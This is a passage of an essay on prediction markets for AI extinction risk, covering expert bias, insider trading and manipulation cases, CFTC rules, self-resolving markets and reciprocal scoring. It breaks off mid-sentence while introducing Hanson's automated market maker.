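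AI can also do the judging. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents settle 1,499 forecasting questions, with an accuracy of about 95%. A human expert checked a random 100 of them, so a sample again stood in for the full set. With a sample of that size, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

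How accurately language models settle prediction markets depends on the subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a single language model settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. Another system gets about 90% right for half a cent per question. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models were poor at predicting which Polymarket settlements traders would dispute, but reliable at deciding the disputes once they arose. All of these questions have answers that someone can look up, unlike the question of whether an essay justifies a P(doom) of 7%.

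*My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* suggests using standard AI systems to settle subjective questions. Researchers can freeze a model, give it the same evidence twice and get the same answer, which no human expert can guarantee. The model could also research every claim, so the rewards wouldn't need to be scaled up.

But if forecasters have the same evidence as the model that acts as judge, and can run that model themselves before betting, their forecast adds nothing to its verdict. They would have something to predict only if the judge were a future model or would be given evidence they did not yet have. Forecasters would also have a strong reason to study the model's quirks.

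### Learning the expert's habits

As in the Bengio market, forecasters can earn money by learning the expert's habits, including biases, but gain nothing by correcting those biases. A commenter on *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* compared the forecasters to employees who get no reward for telling their boss about a bias.

Gao and colleagues' formula shows how this affects effort. Suppose a forecaster knows that a certain expert nearly always says about 10%, and can earn an expected $580 on a checked claim by predicting that. An hour of reading would raise this to $600. With a one in ten chance of a check, the reading adds $2 to expected earnings but costs $30, so the bonuses would have to be 15 times larger to make it worthwhile. Such shortcuts are not a great worry in Gao and colleagues' model because the trusted evaluators make mistakes but have no bias, so a shortcut that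 predicts their verdicts well is also informative about quality. When the expert is biased, a shortcut can be useless for judging quality even if it predicts the verdict perfectly.

The experiments with people support different conclusions. Perez's winning entry is a fairly clear case of predicting the person. But Van Nostrand's forecasters did far better than her own priors, and she presumably knew her habits better than they did, so they must have learned something about the claims, or at least about the sources she would end up reading. These results don't show whether her verdicts on British history were right.

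SCORE, a large American project on the reliability of research, offers a better test because some of its predictions were later checked against new studies. The project took claims from 3,900 social science papers and had people and machines predict whether each would replicate. Researchers then attempted to replicate findings from 164 of the papers, and 49% succeeded. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters were right about 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures.

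Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems to predict experts' assessments of such claims. The systems' answers modestly resembled the experts', but could not be used to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The experts' judgments contained information about the truth that the systems' answers lacked. This is strong evidence that a forecast can resemble an expert's opinion without sharing what makes that opinion valuable, but it doesn't prove that better imitations would also fail.

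In a competition that began in 2025, teams instead trained their systems on the results of earlier replications. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

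| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The later systems clearly learned something about the claims themselves, but some of the improvement may have come from better AI models rather than from training on the truth. The third round also covered only 41 claims, from a different field.

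Nobody can train a forecaster on past extinctions, but a funder can look for bias in other ways. The Foretold team suggests asking forecasters for two numbers, their prediction of the expert's verdict and their own belief. Someone who predicts the expert well and still disagrees may know something the expert has missed. The funder could also include questions whose answers the funder knows but the expert doesn't, such as whether an AI system passed an unpublished safety test. If the expert's verdicts on those are consistently too high, the forecasts of the other verdicts are probably too high as well.

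Predicting what an expert would conclude helps only with questions that someone can put into numbers. The Foretold team gives the example of a venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict "no investment". They are right 99 times out of 100, but the one company they miss is worth more than all the rest.

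## What traders and the named expert gain from honesty

Van Nostrand had little reason to misreport her conclusions about British history. But people who state a P(doom) in public may want to influence those who hear it. A campaigner may want to alarm the audience, and the head of an AI company may want to calm investors. Markets on estimates pay traders to forecast the number a person states, even if it is slanted.

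### A predictable slant goes straight into the price

Suppose an expert privately puts the risk at 10% but will say 20% in public because 10% attracts no attention. An index contract on the public statement will pay 20 cents, so a trader who sells at 10 cents because 10% is the expert's real opinion loses 10 cents per share. If traders think there is a 70% chance that the expert will say 20% and a 30% chance that the expert will say 10%, the price will be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 cents. The traders are honest, since each trades on what they believe the contract will pay.

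A steady slant matters less to people who only follow changes in the price. If the expert always adds ten points to their private estimate, a rise from 20 to 25 cents still means that traders now expect that estimate to be five points higher. But slants change when people change jobs or join campaigns, so the same rise could mean that traders expect the expert to exaggerate more. A second contract on the private estimate would show which had changed, but it could never be settled because only the expert knows that estimate.

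### What the expert could earn

If the expert holds N shares of the index contract, raising the stated number by ten percentage points earns them an extra 0.10 × N dollars. For 1,000 shares, which would cost $200 at 20 cents each, the gain is $100, and few people would risk their reputation for that amount.

They might still shade the number slightly, because small exaggerations are hard to notice. Suppose that the damage to the expert's reputation grows with the square of the exaggeration, and that a ten-point exaggeration costs the equivalent of $10,000. An expert who cares only about the total would then choose these exaggerations:

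| Shares held | Most profitable exaggeration | Extra payout | Damage to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | $50 | $25 |
| 100,000 | 5 points | $5,000 | $2,500 |

The last row would require other traders to sell the expert 100,000 shares, which is hard to imagine in a market with ten traders.

An expert can exploit a yes/no contract more easily than an index contract. Kendiukhov's market on Yudkowsky pays in full if he claims to be more than 50% sure of doom within a year. An expert holding 1,000 such contracts, each paying $1, would gain $1,000 by saying 51% instead of 50%. With 1,000 index contracts, the same change would gain the expert $10. Bins have the same weakness as yes/no contracts. In the model question for Bengio, for example, moving from 22% to 23% changes which bin pays. A market creator who expects the expert to trade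 should therefore prefer an index contract, although it gives everyone else less to win.

Reputation is also a limited safeguard here, because nobody can prove that an expert who said 22% believed 20%, and no later event will show that 22% was wrong. However, anyone who can see the trades can prove that the expert traded.

Two cases in Astral Codex Ten suggest that money is seldom the main motive. In January 2026 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing 36 seconds before the 65-minute mark, and the Kalshi contract on it ending before that mark jumped from 2% to 100%. Many people suspected her of betting on it, but she could have won only about $4,000, which is little reward for risking her job. Brian Armstrong, the billionaire chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an investor call by reading out words that people had bet on. That market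 was worth about $50,000, and he later described his remarks as trolling. An expert might likewise say 69% because it is funny, without holding any shares.

### Knowing the number and choosing it

An expert can also profit without saying anything false. If the price is 20 cents and the expert's honest answer will be 30%, buying 1,000 shares earns $100. Astral Codex Ten argues that this kind of insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. That is a reasonable defence of someone who only knows the answer, but it doesn't cover someone who can buy first and decide on the answer afterward.

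George Santos, a former US congressman, made about $17,500 by trading a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, while moving its price with his own posts. *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Akin Gump, describes how he bought "yes" and then asked his followers on X which suit he should wear. The price rose and he sold. The next day he called his trip a nightmare, which sent "yes" down. He then posted a video insisting that he would be there, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes later he started buying "no". On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching from an airport, and sold at another profit.

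An expert could move the market price with hints and still give a completely sincere estimate in the end. Saying "My new estimate will shock people" before an interview would push the price up, and saying "I've been reassured by some recent papers" would bring it down again.

### Friends, employers and a leaked statement

Many people may hear an expert's estimate before traders do. A podcast may come out weeks after the recording, and by then its producer, its editor and the expert's press office all know the estimate. If the price is 20 cents and the expert has said 35%, each of them could make 15 cents a share. Kirui (2026), in *CFTC Flags Insider Risks in Prediction Markets as Kalshi Sanctions Two Traders*, reports on an editor who traded contracts about the YouTube channel that employed him.

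A similar leak occurred in AI safety in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed. On 20 May, ten days before the release, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about the statement, opened a market on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Companion markets covered June and July.

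Traders without inside knowledge soon pushed the price from 50% down to 10%. Another user, Firstuserhere, suspected that a letter was coming and made the price jump with bets of about 300 mana, then worth $3. Hyperion, a user who had seen the text, the signatories and the release date, told two others on 23 May, and all three bet heavily on "yes". CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper then unlisted the market and hid some comments, which made people more curious.

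With so many insiders buying, the price should have gone to nearly 100%, but it settled around 50%. Some insiders had agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. Others filled the comments with memes, and some users came to believe the whole thing was a joke. Jack, one of Manifold's top traders, was 95% sure somebody had inside information, but on 29 May he still put the chance of a release that month at only 55%, and he lost a sizeable amount of mana betting against it. The price reached 92% on the morning of the release, when Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, saw it online and bought. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter about 24 minutes later.

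In this episode, insider trading made prices accurate only as fast as the insiders wanted, which counts against the simple view that insider trading makes prices accurate. Several outsiders worked out a week or more early that a statement was coming, but it is hard to see how this helped anyone. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said an early leak could have left the organisation without a press release ready. An expert whose draft interview leaks through a market may also show fewer people the next draft.

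Someone who controls the page used to settle a market can do more damage than someone with advance knowledge. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before settlement, the map named in the rules briefly and wrongly showed the town as captured. The contract paid "yes", and the institute that publishes the map fired a staff member. A market that settled on Wikipedia's list of P(doom) values would be more exposed, because anyone can edit the list.

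### What exchanges and regulators say in 2026

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) separates the danger that traders misuse confidential information from the danger that they influence the event itself. Under the main federal rule against fraud in these markets, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traders may generally use information others don't have unless they deceived someone or broke a duty to whoever supplied it.

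The CFTC's case against Santos was its first for manipulation in a prediction market. The agency presumably chose that charge over insider trading because, as Akin Gump points out, nobody can steal information from themselves. By the same logic, an expert who quietly bought contracts on their own P(doom) and then answered truthfully might break no federal rule, while an assistant who traded on the expert's unpublished answer could face an insider-trading charge.

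Kalshi's own rules are stricter. They bar anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), another rule bars anyone with material non-public information about the event, however they got it. Kalshi banned Santos permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356. The CFTC made him give up his profits and pay another $17,500, and banned him for three years from the exchanges it registers. The two penalties add up to about five times his profit. If every offender faced the same terms, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught passed about one in six.

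On 22 September 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on "mention markets", which settle on whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or interacts with someone. Staff now presume that these contracts are easy to manipulate, and an exchange that wants to list one has to show that its safeguards are adequate (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*). The advisory does not ban any contracts outright. Staff will consider whether the person has legal or professional duties that would deter cheating, whether others could pressure them, whether the public can verify what they did, and whether the exchange has controls designed for that contract.

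The reasoning applies to any contract that depends on one person's conduct, so it would probably cover a contract on Bengio's next P(doom). A recorded interview would make his answer easy to verify. But he has no professional duty to state a particular probability, and a persistent interviewer could persuade him to raise or lower it. A contract on several experts' average estimate might work better, though an earlier CFTC advisory in March also raised concerns about sports contracts that depend on "a small group of individuals", according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026).

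The CFTC also approved a broader rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule covers contracts involving crime, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, so a contract on what an expert says should mostly fall outside it. The June draft would have counted unclear settlement rules and the risk of insiders exploiting secrets as reasons to ban a contract within its scope, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

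### When the expert looks at the price

Armstrong told investors that he had been tracking the market on his own call. An expert who follows a market on their own P(doom) might treat the price as evidence about AI and move toward it. Let b be the expert's private estimate before looking, w the weight they give to the price p, and s the slant they add in public. The statement Q and the price are then

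Q = (1 − w)b + wp + s

p = E[Q].

If traders know b, w and s, the only price consistent with both lines is

p = b + s/(1 − w).

For the expert who starts at 10% and adds ten points in public, the price is 20 cents if they ignore the market (w = 0). If they give the market half the weight, the price is 30 cents. The expert sees 30%, revises their private estimate from 10% to 20%, and publicly says 30%, as the market forecast. The price already included the slant, but the expert mistook the price for other people's opinion of the danger and added the slant again. With a weight of 0.8, the price would be 60 cents.

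With no slant, the formula gives p = b for any weight below one, but traders have less reason to correct mistakes as the weight on the price rises. If the price is 40 cents and the expert's independent view is 10%, an expert who ignores the market will say 10%, and a seller makes 30 cents a share. An expert who gives the price half the weight will say 25%, and the seller makes 15 cents. The profit from correcting an error is 1 − w times the error. If trading costs 3 cents a share, nobody gains by correcting a price within 3/(1 − w) cents of b, which is 15 cents when w is 0.8. If the expert only repeats the price (w = 1), any price will match the expert's estimate, so traders can't profit by correcting it.

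In a thin market, an outsider can distort the price for a few dollars, and an expert who moves their estimate toward that price will then repeat part of the error in public. The expert can reasonably learn from traders who have read a study they missed, but asking for the study would work better than copying the price.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to bar experts and the people around them from trading. This protects ordinary traders, who may otherwise leave. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that a platform could lose liquidity if ordinary traders come to believe that they are always betting against insiders. But a ban also removes the best-informed traders from the market. In March, the CFTC asked for comments on how to balance those two effects, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*. For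 a market on one person's estimate, a ban on that person seems clearly worthwhile, because other traders can still study everything they have said. A ban on the person's friends is harder to enforce. On Polymarket, a pseudonymous trader called AlphaRaccoon made $1 million by getting 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right, and according to Astral Codex Ten there was no good way to find out who it was.

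Disclosure would let the expert trade in the open. If Bengio visibly bought at 20 cents, other traders would infer that his answer would be higher and push the price up before he could buy much. But if a friend secretly bets the other way, a public trade can mislead people, much as Santos's posts did. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027. This should help investigators, but it doesn't tell other traders who is on the opposite side of a bet.

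With a sealed statement, the expert gives a number to a trusted third party before the market opens, and the third party reveals it at settlement. This stops the expert from adjusting the answer to suit a bet or drifting toward the market price. However, anyone who has seen the number can make a riskless profit, and the market forecasts only what the expert thought on the day of sealing. That defeats the purpose of asking an expert who will have learned more by settlement. A better compromise for the model question would be to stop trading on 31 October 2027, the day before the creator writes to Bengio. He would still answer with the latest evidence, and nobody could trade on his reply, though he could still have looked at the price in October.

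Fixed wording stops an interviewer who holds shares from steering the answer with a phrase like "Surely it's at least 30%?" An expert who has already decided to exaggerate can still do so, and some experts who would answer in conversation will ignore a form.

With an average of ten experts' estimates, a ten-point exaggeration by one expert earns $10 on 1,000 shares instead of $100. A median is usually even harder for one person to move. Neither method removes a slant that all ten share, and if they all consult the price, its feedback into the result is just as strong as with one expert. The organiser also has to persuade ten people to reply. If the organiser publishes only the average and keeps the individual answers secret, each expert has less of an audience to impress, which should reduce the slant. However, the public then has to trust the organiser to calculate the average correctly.

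Play money shrinks the winnings further. At the 2023 exchange rate, a ten-point exaggeration on 1,000 Manifold shares would have been worth about a dollar. But the insiders who traded on the CAIS statement were also trading in mana, Manifold's play money, and one trader put in more than 150,000 mana, about $1,500, after privately confronting Firstuserhere. Small stakes also give traders less reason to spend an afternoon reading Bengio's recent papers, so the market may attract little research.

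## Settling on other forecasters' answers

A market on Bengio's next P(doom) works badly if he exaggerates, copies the market price or doesn't answer the market creator's email. A sponsor can avoid relying on one expert by paying forecasters according to what other forecasters say. Forecasters can then collect without waiting until 2100 or having to survive a catastrophe. However, their forecasts are not checked for accuracy against anything outside the group.

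### Paying on the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which people report probabilities one at a time, each using all the earlier reports and their own knowledge. After every report, the market has a small fixed chance of stopping. The final report then replaces the outcome. The market pays the last few people a flat fee and pays everyone before them for moving the forecast closer to the final report.

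The payment uses cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability predicts another. If the final report is r, a person who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is positive if q predicts r better than q₀ did, and negative if worse. Suppose the question is whether AI will kill every human before 2100. The forecast starts at 10%, the sponsor multiplies each payment by $100, and only the last person gets the flat fee. Ann, Ben and Cara report in turn, and the market happens to stop after Cara.

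| Forecaster | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | $8.49 |
| Ben | 15% | −$2.65 |
| Cara | 25% | $5 flat fee |

Ann gains because she moved the forecast toward Cara's 25%, and Ben loses because he moved it away. Ben would have done best to give the average value he expected for the final report, which would be 25% if he thought 15% and 35% were equally likely.

The sponsor pays Ann and Ben about $6 in total. Because the payments partly cancel, the most the sponsor could pay with a starting forecast of 10% is about $230, however many people took part. The same scheme works with shares that people buy and sell. Each share would pay whatever probability the last person gives, like an index contract on Bengio's P(doom), except that the probability would come from an unknown trader instead of Bengio.

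### When honesty pays

Ann has a reason to be honest if Cara will believe her and add further evidence, because Ann's best forecast of Cara's report is then her own belief. This follows from the law of iterated expectations.

But Ann can also influence the report that determines her pay. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence supports either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing and will roughly repeat the first one's report. If the evidence supports 49%, the first forecaster earns about 2 cents, on the scale used above, for reporting 49% and about $64 for reporting 99%, because the second forecaster will agree and the payment rewards a large move that the final report confirms.

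The remedy is to have more people report between the first forecaster and the last, so that their evidence outweighs the lie. The paper gives a formula for how many are enough. If everyone has a clue that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters keep any one person's lie from shifting the expected final report by more than a percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Forecasters that close to the end must get the flat fee because they could still profit by lying. A sponsor who wanted 50 people on performance pay and 21 on flat fees would give the market a 1 in 71 chance of ending after each report.

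The proof that honesty pays makes several assumptions about what people know:

- Everyone is risk-neutral, reasons perfectly and knows that the others do too.
- Everyone would agree if they had the same evidence.
- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, once the true answer is given.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, but nobody's is close to decisive.
- Later forecasters can work out each person's evidence from their report.

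The last forecaster must also report honestly and have enough evidence beyond what the forecasters paid for performance have. A flat fee gives the last forecaster no reason to lie, but also none to do any work.

These are demanding assumptions for a question about extinction. People who forecast AI risk read many of the same papers, and Yampolskiy and LeCun would probably still disagree after reading all of them. There is also a less obvious problem. Rearranging a formula in the paper gives the share of a lie that survives in the expected final report:

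E[r(1 − r)] / (q(1 − q)).

Here q is the false report, and the average is over the final reports that someone who believed q would expect. The quantity r(1 − r) is close to zero only when r is close to 0 or 100%, so the effect of the false report fades only if the last forecaster ends up nearly certain.

Suppose Ann believes 20% but says 30%. If later evidence would typically move people who trust her to 20% or 40%, then 0.20/0.21, or 95%, of her exaggeration would remain in the final report. That report would average 29.5%, and Ann could expect to earn $14.72, compared with $4.44 if she were honest. If later evidence would instead move the forecast to 1% or 99%, only 5% of the exaggeration would remain, and she could expect to earn $2.50 by lying.

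The honesty result therefore does not cover extinction by 2100, because it applies only to questions that the forecasters could almost answer by pooling what they know.

### Predicting another team

Reciprocal scoring uses groups instead of a sequence. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person for predicting the other team's median. If the other team's median is 12%, someone who said 10% earns more than someone who said 20%. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used this method.

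Each forecaster should reason that the people on the other team are careful and trying to find the right answer, so the best way to predict their answer is to find the right one too. Karger and colleagues illustrate how forecasters can instead agree on an answer without doing the work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that it would lead them to the same answer, they have to do it too in order to win.

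A team member may also know something that the other team doesn't. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two people who get a reward if they put the same label on a picture. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person may not know the species. Similarly, a forecaster who has found an obscure study does better to ignore it unless the other team will probably find it too. Large teams that share their findings reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

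### How well it worked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people from the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly assigned to three groups. In each of two groups, the five best forecasters would win $100, but the two groups were judged by different criteria. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

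The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers mean smaller errors. One measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the other uses all five points on the range they gave.

| Group | People | Prizes depended on | Error, middle estimate | Error, full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
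| Ordinary scoring | 423 | What happened | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | What the superforecasters said | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | What happened | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People paid to match the superforecasters gave middle estimates that were about as accurate as those from people paid to be right. They did somewhat worse on the full range (p = 0.03), but still clearly beat the control group on both measures. This is good evidence that promising people a reciprocal score makes them try harder.

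People in the reciprocal group, who were paid to match the superforecasters, don't seem to have learned much about how superforecasters think. For new cases in India on 30 June, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group, 118,000 among people paid to be right, and 75,000 among superforecasters. Most people in the reciprocal group had probably just forecast the number of cases.

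As Lehmann points out, however, the participants predicted the answers of a separate panel, not each other's. They may have assumed that the panel's answers would be close to the truth. The superforecasters' own prizes depended on what happened, so they had a strong incentive to be accurate. The experiment therefore supports paying people to predict a panel whose own answers are scored against real outcomes. It is much weaker evidence for scoring two groups only against each other, which a question about extinction would require.

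A second study did use two such groups. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the totals. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match).

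The teams could still be wrong, and could easily make the same mistakes, because they had access to the same epidemiological models and news. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but the country had nearly three times that many by the end of September. Later studies supported their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

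Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but that the difference averaged only 15%.

### The missing anchor

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a contest in which people win by picking the faces that most other contestants will pick, so each contestant tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who disagrees with the price can wait for the outcome to show they were right. A market that settles on its own participants' answers has no independent outcome to wait for, so any number can persist as long as all the participants expect it.

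The market with Ann, Ben and Cara can penalize honest forecasts. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, perhaps because that was the median in a well-known survey of AI researchers. If the final report is 5%, Ann earns $1.67 for moving the forecast from 10% to 5%, and Ben loses $9.39 if he then honestly says 20%. He would do better to repeat 5% and earn nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the uniform outcome is less plausible because repetition pays nothing to anyone after the first person, whereas people can expect to earn money in an honest market. This would matter if forecasters could choose together how to behave, but Ben can't make the market honest alone.

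Settling everyone's payment on the same final report prevents one way of gaming the payments. A sponsor might prefer to pay people sooner, by comparing each report with the one a fixed number of places later. If that number were even, people could alternate between reporting 0 and 100%. Everyone would then seem to have made a huge correction that a later report confirmed, and the formula would give them unlimited payments.

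Another defence is that the question itself is the most obvious guide to what others will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that under reciprocal scoring, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, call a similar idea the face value hypothesis. They argue that the content of the question is the only thing everyone can be expected to notice, so traders will bet as if the market would settle on the true answer.

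That seems plausible for an obscure question, but forecasters on AI risk can easily notice the survey median of 5%, Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and the Metaculus forecasts. They might settle on one of these numbers without asking whether it is right.

### Markets that settle on their own price

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested their hypothesis with imaginary urns of black and white balls. Six people took part in ten rounds, randomly divided each time into two markets of three. In both markets, they bet on the probability of drawing a black ball. One market settled on the actual share of black balls and the other on its own closing price. Participants received a random draw from the urn every minute, five in all, and could bet after each. The market then closed at an unannounced time, which made it risky to wait until the last moment to push the price.

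The root-mean-square error of the closing prices, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 18 percentage points in the ordinary markets and 11 in the self-settling ones. Most of the difference came from one round in which the urn had 28% black balls, the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-settling one closed at 24%. Without that round, the error was about 12 points for both.

This shows that a market can settle on its own price without drifting from the facts, but the test was tiny and its conditions were unusually favourable. The instructions told traders that the closing price would represent the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged them to answer the question as written. They also had a steady supply of independent evidence and no well-known answer to copy. Two of the six traders could not clearly explain afterward how the two kinds of market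 paid. Nobody tried to manipulate the price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that even a hint of manipulation might destroy traders' trust that others are betting on the facts.

A later experiment, reported in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, supports the same conclusion. Prices in matching ordinary and self-settling markets moved together much more closely than prices in randomly paired markets, and the average accuracy of the two kinds was "practically equivalent".

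The lack of an outcome to settle on matters less when the sponsor wants to measure opinion. Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, discuss markets that pay without waiting for an outcome and can serve as "preference markets". Traders' agreement on which product people like may be all the sponsor needs, but traders can agree that the risk of extinction is 5% and still be wrong.

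*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) suggests a variation that would at least reveal traders' reasons. Its play-money market would settle by a random draw, with the final price setting the chance that contracts pay out. Traders would place a bet and then publish their evidence, hoping to persuade others to move the price their way. But, as in the Future Fund's contest, they could also profit by persuading others of something false.

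### Recent evidence

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence for them was too sparse and weak to recommend any for practical use yet. One reason is that most are hard to explain, and people who don't understand how a report affects their pay have little reason to respond to the incentive. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage here because "predict what the other team will say" is easy to understand. Srinivasan and colleagues analyzed their market only in theory and said experiments were the most important next step.

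The most relevant recent test in Lehmann's review is a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues. Paying people for closeness to a combination of other people's forecasts made them more accurate than simply asking for their opinion, and worked about as well as scoring them on what happened. This is encouraging for questions about rare disasters. In a less encouraging 2018 study, people forecast the box-office revenue of Australian films. They were much more accurate on questions scored against the actual revenue than on questions scored against the group's median, although the first set may have been easier.

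*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would score some long-range predictions by comparing them with other people's predictions. The system would sensibly label these scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts, but the paper does not test whether the provisional scores would reflect accuracy.

### Which questions to ask

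The self-resolving market is best suited to questions whose answer is already known in parts by different people, such as whether any leading AI company hid a serious safety failure last year. Employees, contractors and outside testers might each know a little and together know nearly everything. An ordinary market might never settle, because the answer might never become public. The sponsor would still have to recruit dozens of well-informed people and stop them from coordinating.

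For extinction by 2100, reciprocal scoring seems the better choice because it doesn't require the group to approach certainty, though it does need a panel that others have good reason to trust. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using it to judge which questions are most informative, which explanations are most insightful and which measures would reduce the risk most. They acknowledge that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

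This method is probably most useful for comparing policies. One panel can estimate the current risk, and another can estimate the risk if a treaty took effect tomorrow with everything else unchanged. This separates the treaty's effects from the reasons for signing it, whereas prices in a conditional market can reflect both. Forecasters can also be paid without anyone having to sign the treaty or choose at random whether to sign it.

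The payment formula needs care when the risks are small. In the COVID-19 study, pay depended on the squared distance from the other team's median. Applied to probabilities, that rule would penalise a forecaster who said 30% when the other team said 20% over 120 times as much as one who said 1% when the other team said 0.1%. The second forecaster would lose very little despite overstating the risk tenfold. Under the cross-entropy formula, with payments multiplied by $100, the first would lose $2.57 and the second 67 cents.

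A sponsor can also mix in questions with checkable answers, as when testing an expert for bias, and score the forecasts against what happens. Forecasters who always repeat a familiar number would then lose money on some of them. The sponsor could use the results to choose the next panel, although skill at predicting next month's events may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

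## Thin trading and what it costs to fix

Even when the expert is honest and the contract's rules are excellent, the price can be useless because hardly anyone trades. Only ten people had traded Manifold's market on Bengio's next P(doom) by September 2025. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) calls this the thin market problem. In the extreme case, one person has information about an event and everyone else knows they have none, so nobody will bet against that person and the information never reaches the price. Traders who post an offer and wait also take a risk, because whoever accepts it may have seen news they missed. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which few people trade because few others do.

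### Hanson's market maker

Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to buy and sell at a price set by past trades. A sponsor's subsidy covers its losses. Let y and n be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold, each of which pays $1 if it wins. The cost function is

C(y, n) = b × ln(e<sup>y/b</sup> + e<sup>n/b</sup>),

and a trader who changes y or n pays the difference between the new value of C and the old one. The price of the next sliver of a "yes" contract is

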